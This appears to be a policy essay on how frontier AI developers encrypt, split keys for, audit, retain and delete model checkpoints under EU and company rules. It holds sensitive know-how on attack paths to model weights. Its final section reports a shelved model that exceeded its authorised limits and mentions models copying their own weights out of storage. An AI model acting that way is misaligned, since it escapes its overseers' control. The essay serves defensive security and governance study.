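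Keys also lack the main natural defence of weights, their large size. A transfer limit of 400 KB an hour would delay the theft of one full checkpoint by 570 years, but a thief could send out all 200 data keys in less than a minute. The master key is 64 characters when written out, so somebody could copy it onto a slip of paper. The developer therefore has to rely on hardware that won't release the master key and on strict rules about which servers receive a data key.

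### What encryption stops and what it doesn't

A thief who takes a drive, copies a storage account or finds a carelessly stored backup can't read encrypted data without the key. The USB device that a Heathrow employee dropped in the street would have been harmless if it had been encrypted and the key kept elsewhere.

In the earlier example, a neglected copy had a 10 per cent yearly chance of theft. If the copy is encrypted and the key service has an independent 1 per cent yearly chance of compromise, the chance that both happen in the same year is 0.1 per cent. But a thief can keep the encrypted file and wait. Over ten years, the chance that the service is compromised at least once is 9.6 per cent, and any compromise might give the thief the key.

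Changing the keys can shorten that wait, as OpenAI presumably intended when it began rekeying its prototype's checkpoints after the attack on Hugging Face. The developer can quickly encrypt the existing data keys under a new master key, since this means processing only 6.4 KB, but a thief can still read a stolen copy if its data key leaks. Re-encrypting all 400 TB with new data keys is more thorough and takes 4.6 days at 1 GB a second. Once the developer has destroyed the old data keys, a thief who does not already have them can never read the stolen copy.

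Encryption doesn't stop someone with an authorised account, because the key service is supposed to give them the key. The service can't distinguish the account's owner from a thief who has stolen the login. RAND is particularly concerned about "break glass" access, which lets certain people reach all the encryption keys in an emergency or for legal reasons. This access bypasses many other defences, and some of the departments that have it know little about technology and are easier to attack.

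An intruder who controls the key service can have the hardware module decrypt one data key after another without extracting the master key. RAND expects only a few states to be able to break the foundational encryption methods, but it warns that attackers may find an easier target in how a system generates or manages keys.

The third gap is that encryption at rest does not protect weights in memory. Chips calculate with unencrypted numbers, so the server has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model, and anyone who controls the server at that moment can copy them.

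This gap matters much less for an archive that people rarely read than for a model in constant use, whose weights sit decrypted in the memory of many chips day and night. If researchers open an archived checkpoint for one two-week experiment a year, an intruder who controls the servers for a random week has a 5.8 per cent chance ((14 + 7) / 365) of finding it decrypted at some point. If researchers open 10 of the 200 checkpoints in a year, even an intruder who stays all year finds the other 190 still encrypted.

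The key service for a product has to release keys automatically whenever a server restarts. An archive's key service, by contrast, might get ten requests a year, so a person can review each one, and an unexpected request stands out. The developer can also take the master key offline when no one needs to read the archive.

### Splitting the master key among five custodians

Suppose the developer of the 200-checkpoint archive splits the master key into five shares, gives one each to five custodians in different places, and keeps no working copy. Any three custodians can then restore the key inside a hardware module for an approved reading, and the module wipes the key afterwards.

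Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979. The developer picks two random numbers, a and b, and a prime number q larger than any possible key, and calculates

f(x) = M + ax + bx² (mod q)

where "mod q" means keeping only the remainder after division by q. The first custodian gets f(1), the second f(2), and so on. Three points determine a quadratic curve, so any three custodians can calculate M. Two custodians learn nothing, because for every possible M there is a curve that fits their two shares.

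As an example with small numbers, let M = 7, a = 3, b = 5 and q = 17. The shares are then 15, 16, 10, 14 and 11. The first three custodians recover the key by calculating 3 × 15 − 3 × 16 + 10 = 7.

Splitting the key protects against theft by collusion but makes it possible to lose the archive permanently. Three dishonest custodians can restore the key, and if three shares go missing, the remaining two are useless. If each custodian fails independently with probability p, then

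P(at least three of five fail) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

Suppose that each custodian has a 1 per cent chance per year of turning dishonest or letting a thief have the share, and a 5 per cent chance of losing it, perhaps through a broken device or a forgotten PIN. Thieves then have about a 0.001 per cent chance of obtaining the key, and the chance of losing it permanently is 0.12 per cent, more than a hundred times higher.

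| Arrangement | Yearly chance that thieves can restore the key | Yearly chance of permanent loss |
|---|---|---|
| One custodian with the whole key | 1% | 5% |
| Any one of five | 4.9% | 0.00003% |
| Any two of five | 0.1% | 0.003% |
| Any three of five | 0.001% | 0.12% |
| Any four of five | 0.000005% | 2.3% |
| All five | 0.00000001% | 22.6% |

Requiring three shares instead of two makes sense if the developer considers theft of the key at least 1.2 times as bad as losing the archive. Requiring four instead of three makes sense only if theft is at least about 2,200 times as bad. The case for four is weaker still because colluding custodians would also need to obtain the encrypted files.

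If the developer checks all the shares every year and replaces any that are missing, the chance of losing the archive within ten years is about 1.2 per cent. If it never checks, losses accumulate. Each share then has a 40 per cent chance of being lost within the ten years, and the chance of losing the archive rises to 32 per cent. The formula does not account for a fire or a faulty batch of devices, either of which could destroy several shares at once.

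When custodians change jobs, issuing five new shares of the same master key doesn't cancel the old ones, so three former custodians who kept their shares could still restore the key. The developer has to create a new master key, re-encrypt the 200 data keys with it, and replace the old encrypted data keys in every backup.

RAND's benchmark for SL5 includes an "irrecoverable key policy", which rules out alternative ways of retrieving a key. A spare master key in the chief executive's safe would break that rule. Five key shares arguably comply if they are the only way to restore the key, but the developer must then accept the risk of permanent loss. Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard for SL5 lists split knowledge, in which no single person knows the whole key, as one way to enforce two-person authorisation for operations on the most sensitive keys.

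### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to protect weights while a model runs. The weights stay encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the hardware, which even the machine's administrator can't read. Before the key service releases a data key, it requires remote attestation, in which the chip measures the software it has started and signs the result with a secret key built into the chip by its manufacturer. If the signature is genuine and the software is approved, the service sends the data key in a form that only that chip can decrypt.

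The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the strategic next step for protecting weights. RAND included it in Security Level 4 (SL4), but in mid-2024 described the technology as nascent and not ready for production. When Gekker and colleagues asked experts to rank security priorities by importance, confidential computing came fourth. A tamper-proof module for weights, which would protect a model much as a hardware security module protects keys, came eighth.

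In March 2026 Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in the security of commercial AI chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a protected area of the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify code, so an attacker who breaks into that area may also defeat the AI chip's protection. The draft standard requires the AI chip to control its own memory and block the rest of the server from accessing it, whatever software the server runs.

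Manufacturers also don't promise that their designs will withstand physical attacks. The chip has to compute with unencrypted numbers, so someone who can probe its cores or memory might read the weights. The draft therefore calls for tamper protection around the cores and memory, which could include wiping the data when it detects an attack. The trillion-parameter model needs at least 25 chips, so the connections between them need encryption too.

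A chip can also leak weights while running only approved operations. If one approved operation selects part of a table and another sends out a result, a compromised server could alternate between them until it had copied the whole model. Thiergart and colleagues describe two possible remedies. The chip's built-in software could check the order of operations, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that also removes the need to trust the main processor. Alternatively, engineers could merge operations into larger ones and verify each as a whole, which would not require the manufacturer's help but might make the software more complicated.

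The draft leaves open whether either remedy would work for the jobs developers run, including research into a model's internals, a common reason to open an old checkpoint. These limits matter less for an archive than for a product, because an archive doesn't need thousands of chips in several data centres. The developer can open old checkpoints on one small cluster in a guarded room, which provides the physical protection that the chips lack. Confidential computing doesn't stop an authorised user from asking a helpful-only model for harmful help.

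### Erasing a checkpoint by destroying its key

In cryptographic erasure, the developer destroys every copy of the key and leaves the encrypted file where it is. The main American guidance is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88 Revision 2), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released on 26 September 2025 to replace a 2014 version.

Other ways of erasing a file are less thorough than they seem. NIST's July 2025 draft revision explains that flash drives contain spare cells that users can't reach, so overwriting may leave old data behind. In its example, a drive with 1,024 GB of physical space offers the user only 900 GB. Cloud customers have no access to the physical drives at all, and according to the draft, cryptographic erasure may be their only option. Cryptographic erasure typically takes a fraction of a second, however large the file is.

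For an archive, the greatest advantage of destroying the key is that the developer doesn't have to find every copy of the checkpoint. A forgotten backup, a partner's replica and a stolen drive become unreadable at once, as long as each contains only the encrypted file and nobody has kept a copy of the key.

Both conditions are hard to guarantee. The draft advises against relying on cryptographic erasure if sensitive data was on a device before encryption was switched on, or if nobody knows whether it was. Destroying the key would not affect a compressed copy that an engineer made before the checkpoint was encrypted, or an unencrypted copy left by a later reading. If researchers open a checkpoint ten times, and each reading has a 2 per cent chance of leaving an unencrypted copy behind, perhaps in a temporary folder, the chance that at least one such copy exists is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per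 cent.

Destroying a key can also fail to protect the data if copies of the key survive. The draft warns against relying on key destruction when someone has backed up the keys or given them to a third party, unless the organisation is highly confident about how and where they were stored. According to NIST's announcement, the final version clarifies when keys managed outside the storage device may be acceptable. This applies to envelope encryption because its keys depend on a separate service.

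Envelope encryption also makes it easy to overlook copies of a key. The encrypted data key is stored next to the checkpoint, so every backup of the checkpoint contains it too. If a developer deletes the data key from the main archive, the checkpoint can still be recovered as long as a backup and the master key both exist. Destroying the master key would make every copy of the checkpoint unreadable, along with the 199 other checkpoints it protects. A developer that wants to erase checkpoints individually needs a third layer of keys, with a separate key for each checkpoint that never leaves the key service and can be destroyed without affecting the others.

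If the service keeps no backup of these keys, a hardware failure could destroy checkpoints that the developer wanted to keep. If it does keep one, the developer has to find and destroy it before calling a checkpoint erased. To erase the whole archive, the developer must also be sure that fewer than three of the five custodians' shares survive, even as secret copies. An auditor can watch a module wipe its key, but nobody can prove that no other copy exists.

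The encrypted file may also still exist when someone finds a way to break its encryption. A machine trying a billion billion keys a second would need around 10⁵¹ years to guess a 256-bit key, but a flaw in the encryption method could make the task much easier. According to RAND, IBM knew by 1974 of a technique that could defeat most ciphers of the time, and the US National Security Agency already knew of it. The public learned of it only in the late 1980s. NIST's draft allows organisations to combine cryptographic erasure with other methods, so a developer can also overwrite or physically destroy the drives it knows about.

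### Using a hash to identify a checkpoint

An auditor who studies an old checkpoint needs to know that nobody has altered it. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, called a hash. Changing even one weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to construct two files with the same hash. A developer can publish a checkpoint's hash when it saves the file, without revealing the weights, and an auditor can recalculate the hash years later and compare the two. For a 2 TB checkpoint, the calculation takes about 33 minutes at 1 GB a second.

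The developer should hash the unencrypted weights in a fixed format, because re-encrypting them with a new key completely changes the encrypted file. The developer can also publish a hash of the encrypted file, so that an auditor can check the stored copy without anyone decrypting it.

The hash function must remain secure for as long as the archive lasts. RAND describes how researchers in 2008 created false security certificates by exploiting MD5, an older hash function that allowed different files to share a hash. In 2012 it emerged that attackers had used the same weakness to forge a Microsoft certificate. A developer that used MD5 today could prepare an innocent checkpoint and a doctored one with the same hash, publish the hash and later show either one.

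Even a secure hash proves only that the file hasn't changed since the developer published the hash. The developer might have doctored the checkpoint before then. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save snapshots of the weights for inspectors to retrieve, and that developers keep enough records to show how training produced those weights.

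Later that year, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud described a test that needs less computation in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The developer hands over its training data and a series of checkpoints, and the inspector looks for signs that each checkpoint was recently trained on the data the developer says came just before it. Liu and Sharma object that such signs don't rule out training on undeclared data. The test gives the developer a reason to keep checkpoints until the inspection is over.

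Liu and Sharma's signed log of fingerprints, published in September 2026, ties each checkpoint to a step in the training run. The fingerprint is a hash of θQ, where θ is a matrix of weights and Q is a fixed matrix whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1. Anyone changing the weights without changing θQ must alter many of them at once, which makes the change easier to catch when the software replays that step. In a simplified model, if the software replays a random 1 per cent of steps and the developer has falsified 300 steps, the chance that it replays none of the falsified steps is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent.

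The method's practical version depends on a disguised program that runs on the developer's machines and signs the log. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge or modify this program, which is a strong assumption about a company with skilled engineers and a motive to cheat. Mathematical proofs of every training step would avoid the assumption, but they are too slow. Liu and Sharma cite a method that takes up to a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to size, one update of the trillion-parameter model could take more than a day.

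Nobody can recover a deleted checkpoint from its hash, because 32 bytes can't hold the information in 2 TB of weights. The developer could try to train the model again, but at the earlier prices, recreating the checkpoint from halfway through a 20-trillion-token run would cost about $83 million in computing. The new checkpoint would match the hash only if every calculation came out exactly the same, and adding numbers in a different order can change the rounding.

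Before destroying a checkpoint's encryption key, a developer can let an auditor test the model and sign its answers together with the checkpoint's hash. Others could then check what that exact model did in those tests.

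## Whether retention should differ by capability

A developer that can lock, open and erase each checkpoint separately still has to decide which ones to keep, how securely and for how long. It could sort them into retention tiers based at least partly on their capabilities, with storage rules and a time limit for each tier. Existing rules link security to capability, but they mostly concern finished models.

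### What the European code requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers can comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the European Commission published in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the code's security rules. The independent experts who led the drafting of these rules assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them.

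Commitment 6 requires a developer to protect each model against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release throughout its life. It exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. Otherwise the duty ends only when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A developer therefore has to protect a private checkpoint for as long as it keeps it, unless a more capable open-weight model appears. Developers may phase in the security measures as a model becomes more capable.

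Under the Code, each version of a model counts separately in comparisons, so the developer has to compare the helpful-only copy itself with the best open-weight model. Publishing the final weights presumably ends the duty for those weights only, though under the Code's glossary this depends on the context.

The Code mentions helpful-only models in its rules on testing, under which evaluators should get the version with the fewest safeguards. Its security rules don't name helpful-only models, base models or intermediate checkpoints, but they refer to "unreleased model parameters", which should include all three. The developer has to keep a secure register of every device and location that holds a copy, encrypt stored files, and check at least every six months which people and programs have access. A checkpoint a researcher has forgotten on a shared disk would break the register rule.

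It is less clear when an unfinished checkpoint becomes a "model". The Act presumes that a model belongs to the strictest class once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. At 6 × 10¹² operations per token, the trillion-parameter model passes that threshold after 1.7 trillion tokens, or about 8 per cent of its pretraining. If regulators treated each checkpoint as a separate model, nearly the whole archive would fall under the strictest rules.

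The exemption is also vague, because the commitment doesn't specify which capabilities have to be inferior. A checkpoint could be worse than an open-weight model at mathematics and writing but better at biology. Elsewhere, the Code uses a stricter comparison to decide whether a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. The new model must score no higher on any relevant test, including tests for the particular danger, and the developer must leave a wide margin for uncertainty. The security exemption includes neither condition. The glossary also doesn't define secure deletion, so a developer can't be certain that destroying a key would count.

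The Code requires developers to keep documents about a model but not checkpoints of its weights. They must keep descriptions of the model's architecture, tests and safeguards for at least ten years after it goes on the market, and records of serious incidents for at least five. The transparency chapter (also reproduced in *Code of Practice*, Zacherl's 2025 unofficial copy of the whole Code) requires them to keep superseded versions of the model's documentation for the same ten years. An investigator in 2034 might therefore find a full description of a model whose weights no longer exist.

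### What the companies' frameworks cover

Most frontier developers publish a policy on severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these policies. Nine set capability thresholds at which a model needs stronger protection, and eleven include measures to protect weights.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies to publicly deployed models and to some that the company uses only internally. Its definition of severe risk includes harm from the "storage" of OpenAI's most advanced models, so it covers archives to at least some extent. For "unreleased model weights", it lists encryption at rest, approval by several people and detailed logs. The chapters on assessing risk don't mention intermediate checkpoints, base models or helpful-only models. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra includes "checkpoint encryption" among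 the measures the company took for that model and similar ones, a phrase that could cover every saved copy.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the Critical level needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026. The company also plans to introduce alignment and security safeguards earlier in development, which would help protect an archive because fewer checkpoints would predate them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) likewise promises stronger safeguards at all stages of training, but a checkpoint can be kept for years after training ends.

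The changes listed in Anthropic's (2026) history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which runs to version 3.3 of 26 May 2026, do not mention intermediate, base or helpful-only checkpoints. Since version 3.0, the policy has involved reports that quantify risk across "all our deployed models", which seems to exclude undeployed checkpoints. According to one entry, Anthropic had finished an internal report on how changes to its "data retention policies" could improve its safeguards, but this probably refers to users' conversations, not weights. The controls that Anthropic planned in 2024, such as replacing standing access with temporary permissions, apply to model weights in general.

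Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm if its developer took no precautions. The passages of version 3.0 that METR quotes don't distinguish between a finished model and its earlier checkpoints.

These policies also differ in what they compare a model with, which matters for storage. The European exemption uses the best model that anyone can download, a standard that keeps rising. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's compares it with a world without generative AI. A checkpoint that crosses either of these fixed thresholds in 2026 will still cross it in 2036, however good downloadable models have become.

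The moving baseline in the definition of marginal hazard is a better guide than a fixed one to how well a developer should guard an old checkpoint. A stored file does no harm unless somebody takes or misuses it, and a thief who can download an equally good model has little reason to steal one. A fixed baseline makes sense for release decisions, because if every developer compared its model only with the last one published, each release could look harmless while the total danger kept growing.

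### How quickly open-weight models catch up

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, the added danger from a stolen model should fall quickly.

Suppose that stealing the released model on its first day would add 100 units of harm, and that this falls in a straight line to zero over L years as open-weight models catch up. If the store has a yearly chance p of theft, the expected added harm from keeping the file indefinitely is roughly

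p × 100 × L / 2

With p at 1 per cent and L at a third of a year, this is 0.17 units. If the hazard never fell, the figure for ten years of storage would be 9.6 units, nearly sixty times as high.

Most of the risk from theft would then come in the first few months, so a developer should put its strictest controls on its newest checkpoints and could relax them later. This also weakens the case for deleting old checkpoints. Deleting a checkpoint after three years would reduce the risk very little, because people could already do most of the same harm with open-weight models.

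Earlier checkpoints start with a smaller lead over open-weight models. If a checkpoint from halfway through pretraining is only as capable as the best closed models were six months before the final model's release, open-weight models overtook it two months before that release.

However, an average lag of four months doesn't show how far behind open-weight models are in biology or hacking, because the lag could vary widely between subjects. If they were two months behind in nine subjects and 22 months behind in biology, the average would still be four months. The lag in biology could plausibly be longer than average, because a developer that publishes its weights has a strong reason to filter hazardous biology out of the training data.

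In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. The estimate is based on only two models, which makes it a weak basis for a storage policy, and it can't be applied to biology. Even a four-month head start may be too long in hacking, since a hacker with a stolen model could use that time to find flaws that nobody else has found. Defenders with vetted access to the closed model get the same head start, which reduces the danger but doesn't remove it for organisations without such access.

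The marginal hazard may also not fall in a straight line. Some abilities are close to all-or-nothing, such as guiding a novice through an entire procedure without a fatal mistake. For these, the marginal hazard stays at 100 until an open-weight model can do the same, which doubles the expected harm. With a two-year lag in biology, the expected harm would be 2 units, about twelve times the first estimate.

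Finally, the lag is limited only because some companies keep publishing strong models. If they stopped, for commercial reasons or because a government forbade it, closed checkpoints would keep their marginal hazard for much longer. A storage rule should therefore be based on a comparison with models that people can already download, not on a forecast of better ones.

### Objections to sorting and deleting checkpoints

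A checkpoint that looks weak when its developer tests it may look much stronger a few years later, because better tools, further training or more computing power per question can bring out abilities that the first tests missed. OpenAI therefore treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound, and the European code requires developers to allow for improvements after an assessment.

But most of these techniques work on open-weight models too. If a new method raises the old checkpoint's score by 20 points and the best open-weight model's by 15, the gap changes by only 5 points. The developer should test both with the same tools at about the same time. This comparison does not help if the checkpoint's training data gave it knowledge that no open-weight model has, so a developer that trained on unusual data should relax its controls more slowly.

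Deletion raises a different worry, because it is irreversible and can destroy evidence. The European code justifies its own record-keeping by pointing out that information about a serious incident may be lost or overwritten before the developer knows that there has been one. The same can happen to weights. Suppose that a problem with a model comes to light 18 months after its release on average, with the same chance in every month. If the developer deletes a checkpoint after T months, the chance that it is already gone when an investigator first asks for it is

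e^(−T/18)

That is 72 per cent for deletion after six months, 26 per cent after two years and 4 per cent after five years. A developer with something to hide could also use a deletion schedule as a pretext for destroying evidence.

The developer could make this harder by fixing the deletion schedule before training starts, giving an auditor a copy of the inventory, requiring someone outside the model's team to approve each deletion, and suspending all deletions after an incident. A deletion that follows a two-year-old schedule is much less suspicious than one that happens in the week after a complaint. These precautions would not help with questions that nobody has thought of yet and that could only be answered by examining the weights.

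The copies that auditors most want may also be the most dangerous. To investigate what a model could have helped a criminal do, an auditor needs a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests. This is a good reason to keep one well-guarded copy, but not the duplicates on test machines or the 4-bit version that an engineer made for convenience. Those add access domains, and auditors can't learn anything from them that they couldn't learn from the original. Auditors can also answer many of their questions using signed results from tests run around the time of release.

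Labels can also be wrong. If each of 200 labels has a 1 per cent chance of error, two will be wrong on average, and a helpful-only model labelled as an ordinary one would go into the wrong store. Sending the model 100 harmful requests would catch that mistake, because an ordinary model refuses most of them and a helpful-only model refuses hardly any. Capability labels are harder to check, because nobody can test every checkpoint thoroughly. The safest default is to put an unlabelled checkpoint in the strictest tier. OpenAI already applies similar reasoning to finished models, and has treated some as crossing a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they had.

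Tiers can increase the risk of theft if each one gets its own store with its own administrators. A second store is worthwhile only if the files in it would be almost useless to a thief. A developer that can't be sure of this would do better to keep everything in its safest store and use the tiers only to decide who may open a file and when to consider deleting it.

### Four tests for a stored checkpoint

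A developer could sort its archive with four tests.

1. Capability. Is the checkpoint weaker than the best open-weight model in every hazardous subject, by a clear margin?
2. Safeguards. Does it lack refusals, removed knowledge or other protection that the released model has?
3. Cost of recreation. What would it cost to make the copy again from the other files the developer keeps?
4. Audit value. Could it answer questions that no other checkpoint, log or signed test result could?

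A checkpoint's capability and safeguards determine how securely to store it. How long to keep it depends on how hard it would be to replace and how useful it is to auditors. A developer may therefore keep a dangerous checkpoint under strict security because it is irreplaceable, but have no reason to keep a harmless one that is cheap to recreate and useless to auditors.

For the capability test, write C for the checkpoint's score in a subject, O for the open-weight model's score and m for the margin. The checkpoint passes only if

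C + m ≤ O

in every hazardous subject. Say that the margin is 5 points. A checkpoint that scores 40 in hacking and 68 in biology, against 55 and 70 for the open-weight model, passes in hacking but fails in biology, because 73 is more than 70. Its average score is 8.5 points lower than the open-weight model's, so a test based on averages would have let it through. The developer should also test the checkpoint after some cheap fine-tuning, since a base model scores too low without it.

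By the cost test, the most sensitive copy, the helpful-only model, is far cheaper to replace than the base model. At the earlier prices, training costs about $8.3 million per trillion tokens, so the 20 trillion tokens behind the base model cost $167 million. Nobody can recover the base model from the released weights unless the developer saved a record of the changes made by later training. Fine-tuning the released weights can produce a helpful-only model, however, and even a generous billion tokens of fine-tuning would cost about $8,000, or one twenty-thousandth of the price of the base model.

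The helpful-only copy has to be recreated from the base model if the released model has safeguards that resist fine-tuning, or lacks knowledge that the developer removed. If instruction training and reinforcement learning together use a tenth as much computing as pretraining, this would cost up to $17 million, still a tenth of the cost of the base model. The new copy would also differ from the old one, so an investigator could use it to learn roughly what the model was able to do, but not to reproduce a disputed test exactly.

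At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing a 2 TB checkpoint costs $480 a year. Saving that money is a poor reason to delete weights that would cost millions of dollars to replace.

### A schedule for six checkpoints

The schedule below is an original illustration with invented capability results, not a rule of any developer or regulator. It applies the four tests to six checkpoints of the trillion-parameter model on the day the developer releases the final version as a closed model. The developer did not filter the training data, and trained refusals are the only safeguard built into the weights.

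There are three kinds of storage. The working store is encrypted, and researchers need one approval to use it. Checkpoints in the restricted store run only on servers with limited output, and each use needs two approvals. The sealed archive is offline, and several custodians each hold a share of its master key.

| Checkpoint | Against the best open-weight model | Safeguards | Cheapest way to recreate it | Audit value | Storage | Review date |
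|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of pretraining | Weaker in every hazardous subject | None | $17 million, from scratch | Low | Working store | 12 months; delete if nobody has used it |
| 50% of pretraining | Weaker in hacking, about level in biology | None | $67 million, from the 10% copy | Medium: helps to date new abilities | Restricted store | Every 6 months; move to the working store once it passes the capability test |
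| Base model | Stronger | None | $83 million, from the 50% copy | High: the origin of every later version | Restricted store while in use, then sealed archive | Every 6 months; keep |
| Helpful-only model | Stronger | None | About $8,000, from the released model | High during testing, then medium | Restricted store during testing, then sealed archive | 6 months; delete unless an auditor or investigator objects |
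| Release candidate that the developer rejected | Stronger | Refusals | Up to $17 million, from the base model | High: shows what the developer knew | Sealed archive | 24 months; delete only with an auditor's consent |
| Released model | Stronger | Refusals | Up to $17 million, from the base model | High | Product security, then sealed archive | At retirement, then yearly; keep if the developer has promised to |

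The cost of recreating a checkpoint depends on which earlier ones the developer still has. Recreating the 50% copy costs $67 million if the developer can resume training from the 10% copy, and $83 million if it can't. If both are gone, recreating the base model costs $167 million. A developer that wants to delete most of its 100 intermediate checkpoints could keep a full training state from every tenth of the run, which would take up 140 TB. It could then recreate any of the others for less than $17 million, provided it also kept the training data in its original order.

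The six-month reviews follow the European code, which requires updated reports at least that often on a developer's most capable models, with some exceptions. That duty applies only to models on the market, so a developer has to set its own review dates for archived models. It should also bring a review forward if a much stronger open-weight model appears, or if somebody finds a new way to get more capability from old models.

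A skilled thief could do similar harm with the helpful-only copy or the base model, but the schedule keeps the base model and deletes the helpful-only copy after six months because the copy costs less to recreate. Deleting it mainly protects against thieves who couldn't remove refusals themselves and against insiders, who could no longer just load a file and would have to start a fine-tuning job that others might notice.

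If open-weight models catch up in four months, most of the added risk from a helpful-only copy has probably gone after two years in the archive, and deleting it then would destroy evidence while barely improving security. A developer should therefore delete such a copy soon after testing or keep it until no one is likely to need it. Biology may be an exception, since open-weight models could take much longer to catch up there.

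Under this schedule, an investigator who arrives a year after the release would find the helpful-only copy deleted. A new version made from the released weights should be good enough for most questions about what the model could do, but for questions about the developer's own tests, the investigator would have to rely on the hash and the signed results. An auditor who finds that unacceptable can object at the six-month review. Agreeing to keep the copy in a sealed archive with a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of theft would add very little risk.

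Different assumptions would change several rows. If the data were thoroughly filtered, the 50% copy would probably pass the capability test in biology on the first day. If a safeguard made the released model hard to alter, the base model and the helpful-only copy would become much more valuable to a thief, and both would belong in the sealed archive from the start.

### Models that a developer decides not to release

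Developers have to decide what to do with frontier models that they never release. On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the company was holding back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed "more time to meet our safety standards". That wording suggests a delay more than a final decision.

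The fault in this case was the model's behaviour when it ran. A file in an archive doesn't act, so storing GPT-6.1 Astra is no riskier on that account than storing a well-behaved model of the same ability. A thief would want the model for its ability and might not care that it exceeds its instructions. The danger returns when somebody loads the model, including a researcher investigating what went wrong. The European code's definition of insider threats covers part of this problem, because it includes models that copy their own weights out of secure storage.

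On the four tests, the shelved model resembles the rejected candidate in the table. It is presumably stronger than any open-weight model. It may well refuse harmful requests, but OpenAI doesn't trust it to stay within bounds. OpenAI could probably recreate something similar from the base model for a fraction of the original cost, though not necessarily with the same fault. The shelved model has unusually high audit value because it is a real example of a serious failure found before release. Researchers could use it to test whether new monitoring methods would have caught the problem, and a regulator could use it to check OpenAI's account. These are good reasons to keep it in a sealed archive, run it only in isolation and review it at fixed dates.

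Keeping the base model makes economic sense because it is by far the most expensive part to replace. It is also reasonable on safety grounds if the fault came from later training. If the fault began in pretraining, further training might only hide it, and a developer that had deleted the shelved model could no longer compare it with the retrained one. OpenAI has not published enough to show at which stage the fault arose.

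Existing rules are weakest for models like this one. OpenAI's post divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Storage is not one of the stages, so a model that fails a review and stays on a disk has no obvious place in this scheme. The company's Frontier Governance Framework mainly concerns models that it has deployed. Its Preparedness Framework goes further, requiring a Critical model to be protected during development whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI has also applied its safeguards for Astra to internal work. It is open to interpretation whether "development" includes years in an archive after the work has stopped.

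The European code has a similar gap. If a model's risks are unacceptable, the developer must not proceed until it has reduced them, but it doesn't have to delete anything. It must keep the weights secure until it publishes or deletes them. However, the ten-year period for keeping documents starts when a model goes on the market, and the developer must give the regulator a full report only by that time. If the developer shelves a model before then, it could delete the weights without those provisions ever requiring it to document the model.
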